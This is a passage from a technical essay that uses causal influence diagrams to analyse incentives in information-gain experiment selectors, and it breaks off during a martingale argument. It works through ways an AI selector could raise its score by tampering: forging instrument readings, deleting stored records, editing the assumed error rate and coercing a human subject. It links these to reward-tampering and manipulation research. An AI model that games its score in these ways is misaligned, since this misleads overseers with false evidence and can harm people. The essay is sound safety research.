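# Incentives of one-step and campaign-level experiment selectors, analysed with causal influence diagrams

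## How experiments are scored and how a diagram reveals incentives

An experiment selector is a program that chooses the next experiment from a set of possible designs. It usually picks the design that is expected to give the most information about an unknown quantity, called the target, such as whether a drug works or which of two theories is right. Statisticians have built such programs for decades, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists successful uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering.

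A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes with special nodes for what a decision-maker chooses and for the score it earns. The arrows alone show which variables the decision-maker could gain by influencing and which variables its choices would depend on. An experiment selector that earns its score by learning may gain by influencing the instruments, people and records it learns through, apart from anything it gains by running good experiments.

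Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether a hypothesis is true. Before any experiment, it gives the hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Its only instrument shows "yes" or "no" and is wrong 20% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

### Scoring an experiment in bits

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of the laboratory's uncertainty. For a hypothesis with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

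which equals 1 bit at p = 1/2 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The laboratory therefore starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the instrument shows "yes", Bayes' rule lifts the probability of the hypothesis to 0.8; if it shows "no", the probability drops to 0.2. Either way the remaining entropy is H(0.2) = 0.722 bits, so one reading removes 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

That number is the expected information gain of the reading: the expected fall in uncertainty about the target once the result is in. Write θ for the target, ξ for the design of the experiment and y for its result. Then

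EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)] = I(θ; y | ξ),

where the expectation runs over the results that the laboratory's model predicts, and I is the mutual information between target and result. Mutual information is symmetric, so there is a second route to the same figure, which starts from how much better one could predict the result if one knew the truth. A correct reading has probability 0.8 for someone who knows the truth and 0.5 for someone who does not, which contributes log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits. A wrong reading contributes log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 bits. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the two come to 0.278 again.

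Rainforth and colleagues point out that the definition requires only a way to simulate targets and results together, so the target can be a parameter, the location of a function's maximum or a future prediction. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea of ranking experiments by expected information to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1956 for experimenters who want only knowledge.

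The score depends on how reliably the result tracks the target. An instrument that errs half the time scores 0 bits. One that never errs scores 1 bit, as does one that always errs, because the laboratory can reverse its readings. The score also depends on the prior. If earlier work had already put the probability of the hypothesis at 0.9, the instrument with the 20% error rate would score only 0.105 bits. A "no" would then lower the probability to 0.69 and raise the entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.89. A single result can therefore increase uncertainty, although results never increase it on average.

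All these figures are computed from the laboratory's own model. If the model assumes a 20% error rate but the instrument's true rate is 35%, the computed score is still 0.278 bits, whereas the true rate would give 0.066 bits. Rainforth and colleagues warn that experimental design is especially sensitive to such mistakes, because the same model is used to interpret the old data and to choose what new data to collect. Their extreme case is a straight-line model, under which the expected information about the line's coefficients is always greatest at the ends of the input range. A selector that relies on this model never tests the middle of the range, where a curve would show.

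### One experiment at a time, or the whole series

Most laboratories run more than one experiment, and there are two ways to extend the score to a series. A one-step selector, also known as a greedy one, scores each design only by the information its own result should give. It runs the best design, updates its beliefs and starts again. With hₜ₋₁ for the history of designs and results so far, its rule is

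ξₜ = the design ξ that maximises I(θ; yₜ | ξ, hₜ₋₁).

A campaign-level selector scores a choice by the information expected from the whole series. Since later designs can depend on earlier results, what it optimises is a policy π, a rule that turns any history into the next design:

π* = the policy π that maximises I(θ; y₁, …, yₙ | π).

As long as the selector updates everything in its model after each result, the expected gains of the single experiments add up to the expected gain of the series. If the laboratory takes two readings with its instrument and their errors are independent, the first has an expected gain of 0.278 bits and the second 0.182, for a total of 0.46. The second gain is smaller because the second reading sometimes contradicts the first and returns the laboratory's probability to 1/2. A one-step selector maximises each term of this sum as it comes up, while a campaign-level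 selector maximises the sum itself.

One-step and campaign-level selectors can choose entirely different experiments. Suppose the hypothesis is that a compound speeds up a reaction, and the only alternative is that it slows the reaction down. One vial contains the compound and the other does not, and a sealed code records which is which. The laboratory has time for two steps, and at each step it can take a reading with its usual instrument, run an error-free assay that shows which vial reacts faster, or open the code. The assay alone gives no information about the hypothesis, and neither does the code, so each scores 0 bits by itself. A one-step selector therefore takes two ordinary readings and gains 0.46 bits in expectation, while a campaign-level selector runs the assay, opens the code and gains the full 1 bit.

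Statisticians call the one-step rule myopic because it ignores how a choice at one step affects the information available at later steps (Rainforth et al.). It is still the traditional approach, and planning a series of experiments takes more computation. Recent methods do most of that computation in advance by training a neural network to act as the policy.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

The laboratory decides which experiment to run and what to announce at the end. The second decision is simpler, and influence diagrams were first meant for decisions of that kind, so it is the better place to start. In this example, the laboratory takes one reading and then announces a verdict, which scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The instrument also prints the reading on paper, where it sometimes smudges and looks like the other answer.

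The diagram has five nodes and six arrows:

- hypothesis → reading → verdict → payoff
- hypothesis → payoff
- reading → printout → verdict

The verdict is a decision node, and the payoff is a utility node, which represents what the decision-maker tries to maximise. The hypothesis, the reading and the printout are chance nodes. An arrow between two chance nodes, or into the payoff, represents a causal influence. An arrow into a decision is an information link that shows what the decision-maker can see when it decides. Here, it can see the reading and the printout but not the hypothesis. The graph cannot contain loops.

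A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to every combination of observations, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. The laboratory's optimal policy is to announce whatever the instrument shows, which is right 80% of the time.

Working out what would have happened under other circumstances takes more than a graph. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a structural causal influence model, which adds to the diagram a random term for each node, independent of all the others, and a function for each node except the decision. The function determines the node's value from its random term and the values of the nodes that point to it. For the reading, the random term is whether the instrument errs, and the function returns the opposite of the truth if it does and the truth otherwise. The decision node has no function until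 someone supplies a policy.

Once a policy is fixed, the random terms determine every variable. An intervention then replaces one node's function with a constant, keeps the random terms unchanged, and recomputes everything downstream. For example, if the hypothesis is false and the instrument is working, an intervention that makes the hypothesis true changes the reading to "yes", and the verdict changes with it.

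### The four incentive concepts

The first step in reading incentives off a graph is to find the observations that cannot help. An observation is useless if, once the decision-maker knows its other observations and its own decision, no path carries information from it to the utility that the decision affects. The test for such paths is d-separation, and it works by looking at each node along a path:

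- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes unless B is known.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), information passes only if B, or something downstream of B, is known. A burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm; for someone who hears the alarm, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

An observation is requisite if the graph alone does not show that it is useless in this way. The laboratory's reading is requisite because it carries information about the hypothesis, which affects the payoff. The printout is nonrequisite because it is connected to the hypothesis only through the reading, which the laboratory already knows. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph. Here, this removes the arrow from the printout to the verdict.

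Everitt and colleagues define four concepts and give an exact graphical criterion for each. Below, D is the decision, U is a utility node, and X is the variable in question.

| Concept | Present on X when | The graph admits it exactly when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | observing X before deciding would raise the best attainable score | X is not downstream of D, and X is a requisite observation once one adds an arrow X → D |
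| Response incentive | every optimal policy changes its decision under some change to X | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | the best attainable score would rise if the decision-maker could also choose how X behaves | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to U |
| Instrumental control incentive | the decision can change the score by way of X, under every optimal policy | the graph has a directed path from D through X to U |

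The value of an observation is the best score achievable with it minus the best score achievable without it. The laboratory is right half the time with no observation and 80% of the time with the reading, so the reading is worth 0.3. Seeing the hypothesis directly would raise the score to 1, so it is worth a further 0.2, though no instrument can show it. The printout is worth nothing to someone who already has the reading.

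Value of control is the amount a decision-maker's score would rise if it could set a given variable, whether or not it has that power. If the laboratory could rebuild the instrument so that it never erred, its score would rise from 0.8 to 1. The score would rise by the same amount if the laboratory could fix the truth of the hypothesis and announce accordingly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) classes the first case as an incentive for information, because control over the reading helps only by making the verdict better informed. The second is an incentive for direct control, since changing the hypothesis affects the payoff by a route that bypasses the verdict. The laboratory can't act on either incentive in this decision, because announcing a verdict doesn't change the instrument or the truth of the hypothesis.

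Instrumental control incentives bring in what the decision can really affect. The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d, and let U(X_d) be the score that would follow if X took that value while everything else followed the policy's actual decision. The incentive is present if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

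According to Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, this condition has to hold for at least one possible set of observations and at least one alternative decision d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, describe the same test more intuitively by imagining that the decision-maker has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts through everything else. If the first copy makes a difference to the score, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In the laboratory's diagram, the payoff is the only variable that passes this test.

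Content recommendation is a case where the incentive does harm. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a program chooses posts to show a user and is scored on clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also shift the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The shifted opinions therefore lie on a directed path from the decision to the score, and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. The program might, for instance, show posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional user is easier to predict. The user's original opinions have value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because the posts cannot change them.

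Response incentives concern influence in the other direction, from the world to the decision. The paper's example is a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of education and so the grade, and that gender has no effect on grades. The high school is therefore a requisite observation and gender is not. Since a directed path runs from race through the high school to the prediction, there can be a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the program. Race has no value of information in this graph, because observing it would not improve a prediction that already uses the high school. If the high school were removed from the inputs, the program could no longer respond to race, but observing race would improve its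 predictions.

### What "admits" means

A diagram's arrows don't specify the functions or probabilities that relate its variables. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a graph admits an incentive when at least one compatible set of functions and probabilities produces it. The incentive is impossible if the graph lacks the relevant path, but finding the path shows only that the incentive is possible and that further analysis is needed.

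In the laboratory example, the path can be present without the incentive. If the prior is 0.9 again, the graph is unchanged and the reading is still requisite. But even a "no" leaves the hypothesis with a probability of 0.69, so the best verdict is "true" whatever the instrument shows, and the reading has no value of information. It still carries 0.105 bits about the hypothesis. Expected information gain measures bits about the target, while value of information measures the improvement in whatever score the decision-maker earns.

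The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. A path that could add a millionth to the score looks the same as one that could double it. The definition of an instrumental control incentive does not specify a direction either, since it requires only that the two expected scores differ.

If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but others may respond to it. For example, with a prior of 0.8 and a reading of "no", the odds on the hypothesis are exactly even, so a policy that bases its verdict on the smudged printout loses nothing and is still optimal. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from instrumental control incentives. A variable with no path to the score has no such incentive on it, even if every optimal policy pushes it the same way. A selector can therefore wear out a shared laboratory machine without having an incentive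 to do so.

The arrows in a diagram must represent the true causal relationships. An appendix to the 2021 paper contains pairs of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives, because one diagram in each pair has a missing or reversed arrow. Data on how the variables vary together cannot distinguish the two. This is less of a problem for a machine, since the people who design the program and its score often know the relevant causes from their own design.

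All four criteria apply to diagrams with a single decision, such as one choice of experiment. They extend to a series of experiments if one treats a whole policy as the decision or holds every choice but one fixed. The theorems describe optimal policies, which real programs only approximate. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes that the system is capable enough to do what serves its goal.

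### From decision analysis to experiment selectors

Influence diagrams were developed to help people make hard decisions. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and he and James Matheson introduced the diagrams in 1984. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues applied the diagrams to machines, to work out from a system's objective and environment what it would have an incentive to observe and control. Their two concepts corresponded to value of information and value of control. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that these concepts overstate what drives a system, since a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. They added two concepts that account for what the system can actually influence, and the 2021 paper combined all four and proved the criteria. Experiment selection became part of the safety discussion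 in 2025, when Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. This system would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world, and would also suggest experiments through a trained generator. Bengio and colleagues argue that research does not require an agent, but they also see a need to guard against a system that, when it designs real experiments, "tries to tamper with the sources of information gain".

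Bengio and colleagues describe that danger in words, without a diagram. Searches of arXiv found no published influence diagram of a selector whose score is information gain, though one may exist elsewhere on the web, such as on a forum. The new step here is applying published theorems to experiment selectors. In related work, *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) gives a method for computing how much a decision-maker can expect to gain from consulting an information source. The information in that setting serves a further decision, whereas a selector is scored on the information itself. The closest precedent is a remark in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) about an agent that observes one variable, O, as evidence about another, Z, which it cannot affect. Such an agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing O to make it more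 informative about Z, but not of influencing Z.

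## The one-step selector and its own measurement

A one-step selector's choice of design can affect its score through the instrument, the reading it gives and the program that turns the reading into a probability, so the diagram should include all three. The diagram below is new, but the criteria for interpreting it come from Everitt and colleagues.

### The diagram, arrow by arrow

The diagram has seven nodes and ten arrows:

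- target → past record → decision
- target → result
- decision → apparatus state → result → belief register → score
- decision → result
- decision → belief register
- past record → belief register

The target here is a fixed fact. The past record is everything the laboratory has measured so far. It depends on the target, and it is all the selector can see when it decides.

The apparatus state is the condition of the instruments, samples and people that produce the result. The decision affects this state because a design can include a warm-up, a recalibration or instructions to a volunteer. The decision also affects the result directly, because it determines which quantity the laboratory measures.

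The belief register stores the probability distributions over the target from before and after the experiment. The past record determines the first distribution, and the result updates it to give the second. The register also needs an arrow from the decision, because the update has to use the chosen design's error rate. A "yes" from a good instrument is stronger evidence than a "yes" from a poor one. The score is the fall in entropy from the first distribution to the second, so the register alone determines it. If the register's model of the experiment is correct, the average fall is the expected information gain.

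There is no arrow from the decision to the target. A target that the experiment itself can change would need one.

### Reading the incentives off the paths

A control incentive on a node requires a directed path from the decision through that node to the score, while value of control requires only a directed path from the node to the score. The selector's only observation is the past record, which affects the register by a path that bypasses the decision. This makes the observation requisite, so the minimal reduction keeps every arrow.

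| Node | Path from the decision through the node to the score | Control incentive | Value of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | none | not admitted | admitted |
| Past record | none | not admitted | admitted |
| Apparatus state | decision → apparatus state → result → belief register → score | admitted | admitted |
| Result | decision → result → belief register → score | admitted | admitted |
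| Belief register | decision → belief register → score | admitted | admitted |

A fixed target has value of control because some truths are easier to establish than others. Suppose that a test never shows "yes" for a false hypothesis but shows "no" half the time for a true one. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2, a "yes" raises the probability to 1 and scores 1 bit, while a "no" lowers it to 1/3 and scores 0.082 bits. The expected score is 0.541 bits if the hypothesis is true and 0.082 if it is false, which averages to 0.311. Making the hypothesis true, while the register continued as before, would raise the expected score from 0.311 to 0.541 bits. The selector cannot do this, just as the recommender in the earlier example could not change its users' original opinions.

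The past record has value of control because the usual instrument scores lower once earlier work has nearly settled the question. The selector would therefore score higher if earlier work had left more uncertainty. But its decision cannot affect past measurements, so the graph admits no control incentive on them.

### A better channel

The most direct way to raise the score is to make the result track the target more closely. If the laboratory recalibrates its instrument and cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, the expected gain from one reading rises from 0.278 to 0.714 bits. A selector that recommends this recalibration is working as intended. The control incentive on the apparatus state includes this case, so deleting every path through the apparatus would remove much useful behaviour along with the harmful behaviour.

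Now suppose the instrument is a volunteer, and the target is whether they took a pill the night before. The volunteer gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, from embarrassment or poor memory. A clearer question and a promise of confidentiality might reduce that to 5%, but so might locking the volunteer in a room until their answer stops changing. Both designs act on the apparatus state, which includes people, and at a 5% error rate both score 0.714 bits.

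These designs have the same graph because they use the same path. Adding numbers to the graph doesn't distinguish them either, because the answers are equally reliable in both cases. The designs differ in what happens to the volunteer, and the information score has no term for that. A rule about permitted designs or a penalty for harm would have to be specified separately.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines a closely related case, in which agents learn what their user wants from data the user provides. Under the paper's assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for the data is to make them more informative. The paper describes this goal as often desirable, but notes that it could lead an agent to forcefully interrogate the user.

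In a later post of the series on causal foundations, Ward, Everitt and colleagues find a control incentive on people who rate a system's behaviour. People have to see the behaviour before rating it, so it can influence them, and their state affects the rating. The post stresses that this incentive is present even in a single interaction, though longer interactions strengthen it. A selector that plans only one experiment can therefore still have an incentive to influence its subject. The post also discusses a definition of manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. A directed path in the diagram is relevant to whether influence is intentional, but the diagram doesn't show whether it is covert.

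Pressure can also produce a volunteer who says whatever the questioner seems to expect. The answers then sound clearer and contain less information.

### A false record

Suppose a design includes a command that forces the instrument to print "1", its code for "yes", whether or not the hypothesis is true. The register's software does not account for the command and uses the 5% error rate from the instrument's data sheet. When the instrument prints "1", the software raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.286 bits. The score is 0.714 bits, the same as for a properly recalibrated instrument. But the result gives no information about the hypothesis, because the instrument would have printed "1" either way.

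A logarithmic score, log₂(q/p), shows the difference, where p and q are the probabilities that the register gives to the true answer before and after the experiment. The forced reading scores log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.926 bits if the hypothesis is true and log₂(0.05/0.5) = −3.322 bits if it is false. Each case has a probability of 1/2, so the expected score is −1.20 bits.

These are the expected values, in bits, for several designs when the hypothesis starts at 1/2:

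| Design | Fall in the register's entropy | True information | Log score against the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual reading: real error 20%, register uses 20% | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Successful recalibration: real error 5%, register uses 5% | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Failed recalibration: real error 20%, register uses 5% | 0.714 | 0.278 | 0.076 |
| Forced "1", register uses 5% | 0.714 | 0 | −1.20 |
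| Forced "1", register allows for the command | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the failed recalibration, a reading moves the register from 1/2 to either 0.95 or 0.05. These are equally far from 1/2, so the entropy score is 0.714 bits whatever the instrument prints and however often it errs. The selector has no control incentive on the apparatus state or the result in this example, although the graph admits both incentives. It gets its extra bits through the register, by choosing a design for which the register uses the 5% figure.

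That changes once the laboratory leans towards an answer. Suppose the hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.9 and the instrument's true error rate is 5%. An honest reading has an expected gain of 0.298 bits, because it sometimes shows "no" and leaves the laboratory less certain than before. A forced "1" always confirms the favoured answer, raising the register to 0.994 and reducing the entropy by 0.417 bits. The forgery now scores better than an honest reading, so the selector gains by controlling what the instrument prints. If the starting probability of 0.9 is sound, the expected log score of this forgery is −0.28 bits.

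The log score obeys a simple identity when the register starts from the correct probability:

expected log score = true information − E[KL(correct posterior ‖ register's posterior)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, so a false record cannot raise the expected log score above the information the result contains. For the failed recalibration, the penalty is 0.202 bits, which lowers the expected score from 0.278 to 0.076 bits. For the forced reading, the result contains no information and the penalty is 1.20 bits.

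Statisticians have built similar measures for models that are wrong by accident. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes an Expected Generalized Information Gain, which measures the information gained or lost relative to a true model when the experimenter plans with a faulty one. It also proposes a quantity for finding experiments that would reveal the fault.

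Scoring against the truth is difficult because the laboratory doesn't know the truth, which is why it runs the experiment. It can still apply the log score to test questions with known answers, in simulations, or later if the answer becomes known. Using the register's own posterior in place of the truth defeats the purpose. After the forced reading, the register gives the hypothesis 0.95, so the score is 0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322, the same 0.714 as before.

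In the diagram, log scoring adds an arrow from the target to the score. Every path from the decision remains, so the graph admits the same control incentives as before. Forging a result no longer raises the score, but coercing a volunteer still yields the full 0.714 bits if the volunteer's answers really are more accurate.

The entropy score is open to forgery because of the structure of the selector's diagram. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent's only reason to influence an observation is to make it more informative, provided that every path from the observation to the score passes through one of the agent's own later actions. The laboratory that announces a verdict meets this condition, because the reading affects the payoff only through the verdict. In the selector's diagram, the result affects the score through the register with no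 decision in between, so the guarantee does not apply.

### One shared model, or two

The selector no longer has an incentive to forge results if it plans with the same model that the register uses for its updates, and that model includes the effect of each design on the apparatus. Under that model, the forced instrument prints "1" with certainty whether the hypothesis is true or false. Bayes' rule then leaves the probability at 1/2, so the expected gain is zero.

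The same holds for subtler forgeries. If a design alters a genuine reading without measuring the target again, the altered reading cannot contain more information about the target than the original, by the data-processing inequality.

Work on idealised learning agents usually assumes a single model of this sort. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, computes expected information gain under the agent's own mixture model, a weighted blend of all the environments the agent considers possible.

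Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave such agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, at the latest once its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. An agent scored on correct predictions would also use the box, because it can make its inputs trivial to predict.

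The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which is scored on how many possible environments its observations rule out. Observations it writes itself rule out none of the environments that contain a delusion box, so to narrow these down it has to look at the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard replies that the arguments for this result are written formally but are not complete proofs, and that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility functions. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that the argument works if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability.

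This agent seeks inputs with high entropy, and noise has high entropy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that agents of this type work badly in random environments because noise distracts them from telling the environments apart. It contrasts them with agents that maximise expected information gain. The outcome of a fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy whether or not the target is known, so the information gain about the target is zero. A selector that scores results by their information about the target therefore gains nothing from a random-number generator if its model is correct.

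Laboratory software often lacks the single model that these arguments need. One program may choose designs, another may run the instrument, and a third may analyse the readings with an error rate that someone entered years ago. The planner may be able to predict how a command will affect the printed result, while the analysis program treats that result as an ordinary reading. In that case, the planner's expected score is an average over what the instrument will actually print, with each result scored by the information gain that the analysis program calculates from it. At a starting probability of 0.9, the expected score would be 0.417 bits for a forced "1" and 0.298 bits for an ordinary reading.

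If the planner also overlooks the effect of the command, it computes the same score for the forced instrument and the honest one. It may then choose the forced one by accident, but not because forgery scores higher. This is ordinary model misspecification. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies one form of it, wrong assumptions about noise. A register that uses a 5% error rate for a forced instrument is an extreme example of that form.

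*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that a wrong model can make information gain favour designs that look highly informative but yield little information. The paper treats design as a game in which "nature", an imagined opponent, chooses the true process that generates the data. An unrestricted opponent always makes the result independent of the target, which reduces the gain to zero, so the paper limits how far the true process may depart from the assumed one. A selector that forces its instrument brings about the same worst case, a result independent of the target, by its own decision, and entropy scoring with a separate register rewards it for doing so.

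The damage from a false record also depends on the later analysis. Rainforth and colleagues explain that a wrong model at the design stage need not spoil the conclusions, because in theory a later Bayesian analysis is still sound if its own model is correct. The −1.20 bits come from an analyst taking the reading at face value. An analyst who knew about the forced "1" would leave the probability of the hypothesis at 1/2, and the laboratory would have wasted only one experiment.

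Bengio and colleagues propose one neural network to generate experiments and another to estimate their information gain. They would train the estimator on outcomes simulated by the Scientist AI, so forcing a real instrument's readings would not raise the generator's training score. The generator could still learn to favour designs whose information gain the estimator overestimates.

### Nodes left out of the drawing

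Removing the apparatus state from the diagram leaves six nodes and eight arrows. The diagram is still correct, because the decision does affect the result. The path criterion now picks out the result and the belief register. But every choice of experiment is supposed to affect the result, so an incentive there does not suggest a problem. The same arrow from decision to result covers measuring a different quantity, recalibrating the instrument, threatening the volunteer and forcing a "1".

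Once the apparatus state is back in the diagram, the path through it is separate from the direct arrow, and one can ask which changes to the apparatus are acceptable. Splitting the node into the instrument, the sample and the volunteer would show that one of these paths runs through a person. This added detail affects which of the selector's incentives appear in the diagram, but not what the selector can do or what it gains.

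Other omissions make a diagram look safe when it isn't. The past record in the diagram is a set of past measurements, which no decision can alter, but the register reads them from a file. If the selector's commands can reach that file, the diagram needs a node for the stored copy between the past record and the register, and an arrow from the decision to that node. The path decision → stored copy → belief register → score then admits a control incentive that the simpler diagram ruled out.

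Deleting the file can raise a design's score. Suppose earlier work had raised the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 0.9, so that the usual instrument would score 0.105 bits. If the design first deletes the file, the register returns to 1/2 and the same reading scores 0.278 bits. The laboratory has lost 0.531 bits of certainty, but the score does not count this loss because it measures the fall in entropy from the new starting point.

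The register's assumed error rate could also have its own node. If the selector can change that setting from 20% to 5% without changing the instrument, the score rises from 0.278 to 0.714 bits, just as it would after a real recalibration.

### Tampering with a reward signal

The closest published parallel is *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, which studies agents that learn to maximise a reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the information that the program receives. Changing the register's assumed error rate is like tampering with the reward function, and forcing the instrument is like tampering with the information it receives.

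The paper illustrates both in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its intended task is to collect diamonds. In one version, one tile sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. Stepping on a tile flips its reward between −1 and +1. An optimal agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. In the other version, the agent and its reward function see only four tiles at a time, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view. It earns the most reward by filling the view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

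In the second kind of tampering, the path runs from the action to the relationship between world and observation, then to the observation and the reward. The selector's path has the same structure, running from the decision to the apparatus state, the result and the score, except that it passes through the belief register just before the score.

The paper also shows that the choice of nodes determines whether an action can be classified as tampering. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, a single state contains everything about the world at one moment. The reward tiles are then like any other tiles, so the model provides no basis for classifying stepping on them as tampering. To do that, someone has to identify part of the world as the reward function and specify the conditions under which it is meant to operate.

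Identifying input tampering likewise requires a judgement about the intended range of variation. An agent that turns its head changes how its observations relate to the world, but this is usually acceptable. A laboratory must decide for itself whether recalibration and coercion fall within the intended range.

The comparison is limited because the two systems differ in what they are supposed to change. The grid-world agent should move diamonds, so its legitimate path to reward runs through the state of the world. An experiment selector should leave its fixed target alone and get reward through the measurement, which it could also tamper with. Blocking all influence on the measurement would therefore prevent more of the selector's useful work than of the grid-world agent's.

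The paper's remarks on learning from user data also apply to the belief register. An agent that infers what its user wants needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of data for each thing the user might want. The designer has to supply this function because the agent never observes what the user truly wants. A likelihood function built for a sensible user does not describe data that the agent has corrupted. Similarly, the register's 5% error rate does not describe the instrument's readings after the selector forces the instrument.

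An agent that shares its observations with its reward function has a weaker incentive for input tampering, because faking the observations also deprives the agent of information it may need for later actions. The net incentive is stronger when the observations are separate. Losing information does not deter a one-step selector, even if it shares every observation with the register, because its score ends with the current experiment and a false reading cannot lower that score later. The paper leaves instrumental goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work, and a score for learning is usually counted as an intrinsic objective.

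## Targets the selector can change

An experiment can change a patient's habits, a person's preferences or next year's stock market, but not the charge of the electron. A patient who has to report every missed pill may miss fewer, and a published forecast can move prices. For a target that an experiment can change, the one-step diagram needs a path from the decision to the target.

### Two graphs

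In the one-step diagram the target is a fixed fact, with arrows to the past record and the result but none coming in, so the graph admits no control incentive on it. A changeable target needs one more node. An arrow from the decision straight back to the target would create a loop, because the target also affects the past record, which the selector sees before it decides. The graph therefore has to separate the condition before the decision from the condition after it, just as the recommender example separated users' original opinions from their shifted ones. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a patient takes a pill on the morning of a test. Without the apparatus state, which plays the same part as before, the graph is:

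- earlier habit → past record → decision
- earlier habit → target
- decision → target → result → belief register → score
- decision → result
- decision → belief register
- past record → belief register

This graph contains the path decision → target → result → belief register → score, so it admits a control incentive on the target by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues. The path lies within a single experiment, so a greedy selector can use it. The earlier habit has value of control but no control incentive, because the decision comes too late to affect it.

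*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example that also needs only one step, a single recommendation. Bob wants his recommender never to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a believer and approves. A recommender scored on Bob's opinion afterwards does best by converting him. The paper's definition of an influence incentive is broader than the graphical one and covers any change in a person that every optimal policy causes, compared with a system that does nothing. For instance, it covers the loss of trust that clickbait causes as a side effect when a one-step recommender chooses it for the immediate click.

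When the target is next year's market, the graph is slightly different because the laboratory gets its result before the target exists. A survey of investors can change their plans, which affect both their answers and later prices. If the score comes from today's register, the control incentive is on the plans, since the prices come too late to affect the score. If the laboratory waits a year and scores the register against the actual prices, the path decision → plans → prices → score also allows an incentive on the prices.

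Research on forecasting has examined this second arrangement. A proper scoring rule scores forecasters so that they maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Most work on such rules assumes that a forecast cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that without the assumption, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early and so cause the inflation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that this incentive arises because proper rules give higher scores on average when the outcome is closer to certain. Its worst-case example is that "a dead human is much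 more predictable than a live one".

Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that remain accurate after publication. When the forecaster has limited influence on a yes-or-no event, they find rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to such a forecast. They prove that this is impossible for more than two outcomes.

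### The martingale argument

Bayes' rule might seem to stop a selector from steering its own beliefs. In the argument for this, T means "the hypothesis is true".

1. The hypothesis is true either along with a "yes" or along with a "no", so P(T) = P(T and yes) + P(T and no).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(T | yes) P(yes) + P(T | no) P(no).
3. A consistent Bayesian moves to P(T | yes) after a "yes" and to P(T | no) after a "no". The sum is therefore the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is, and this average equals its present belief.

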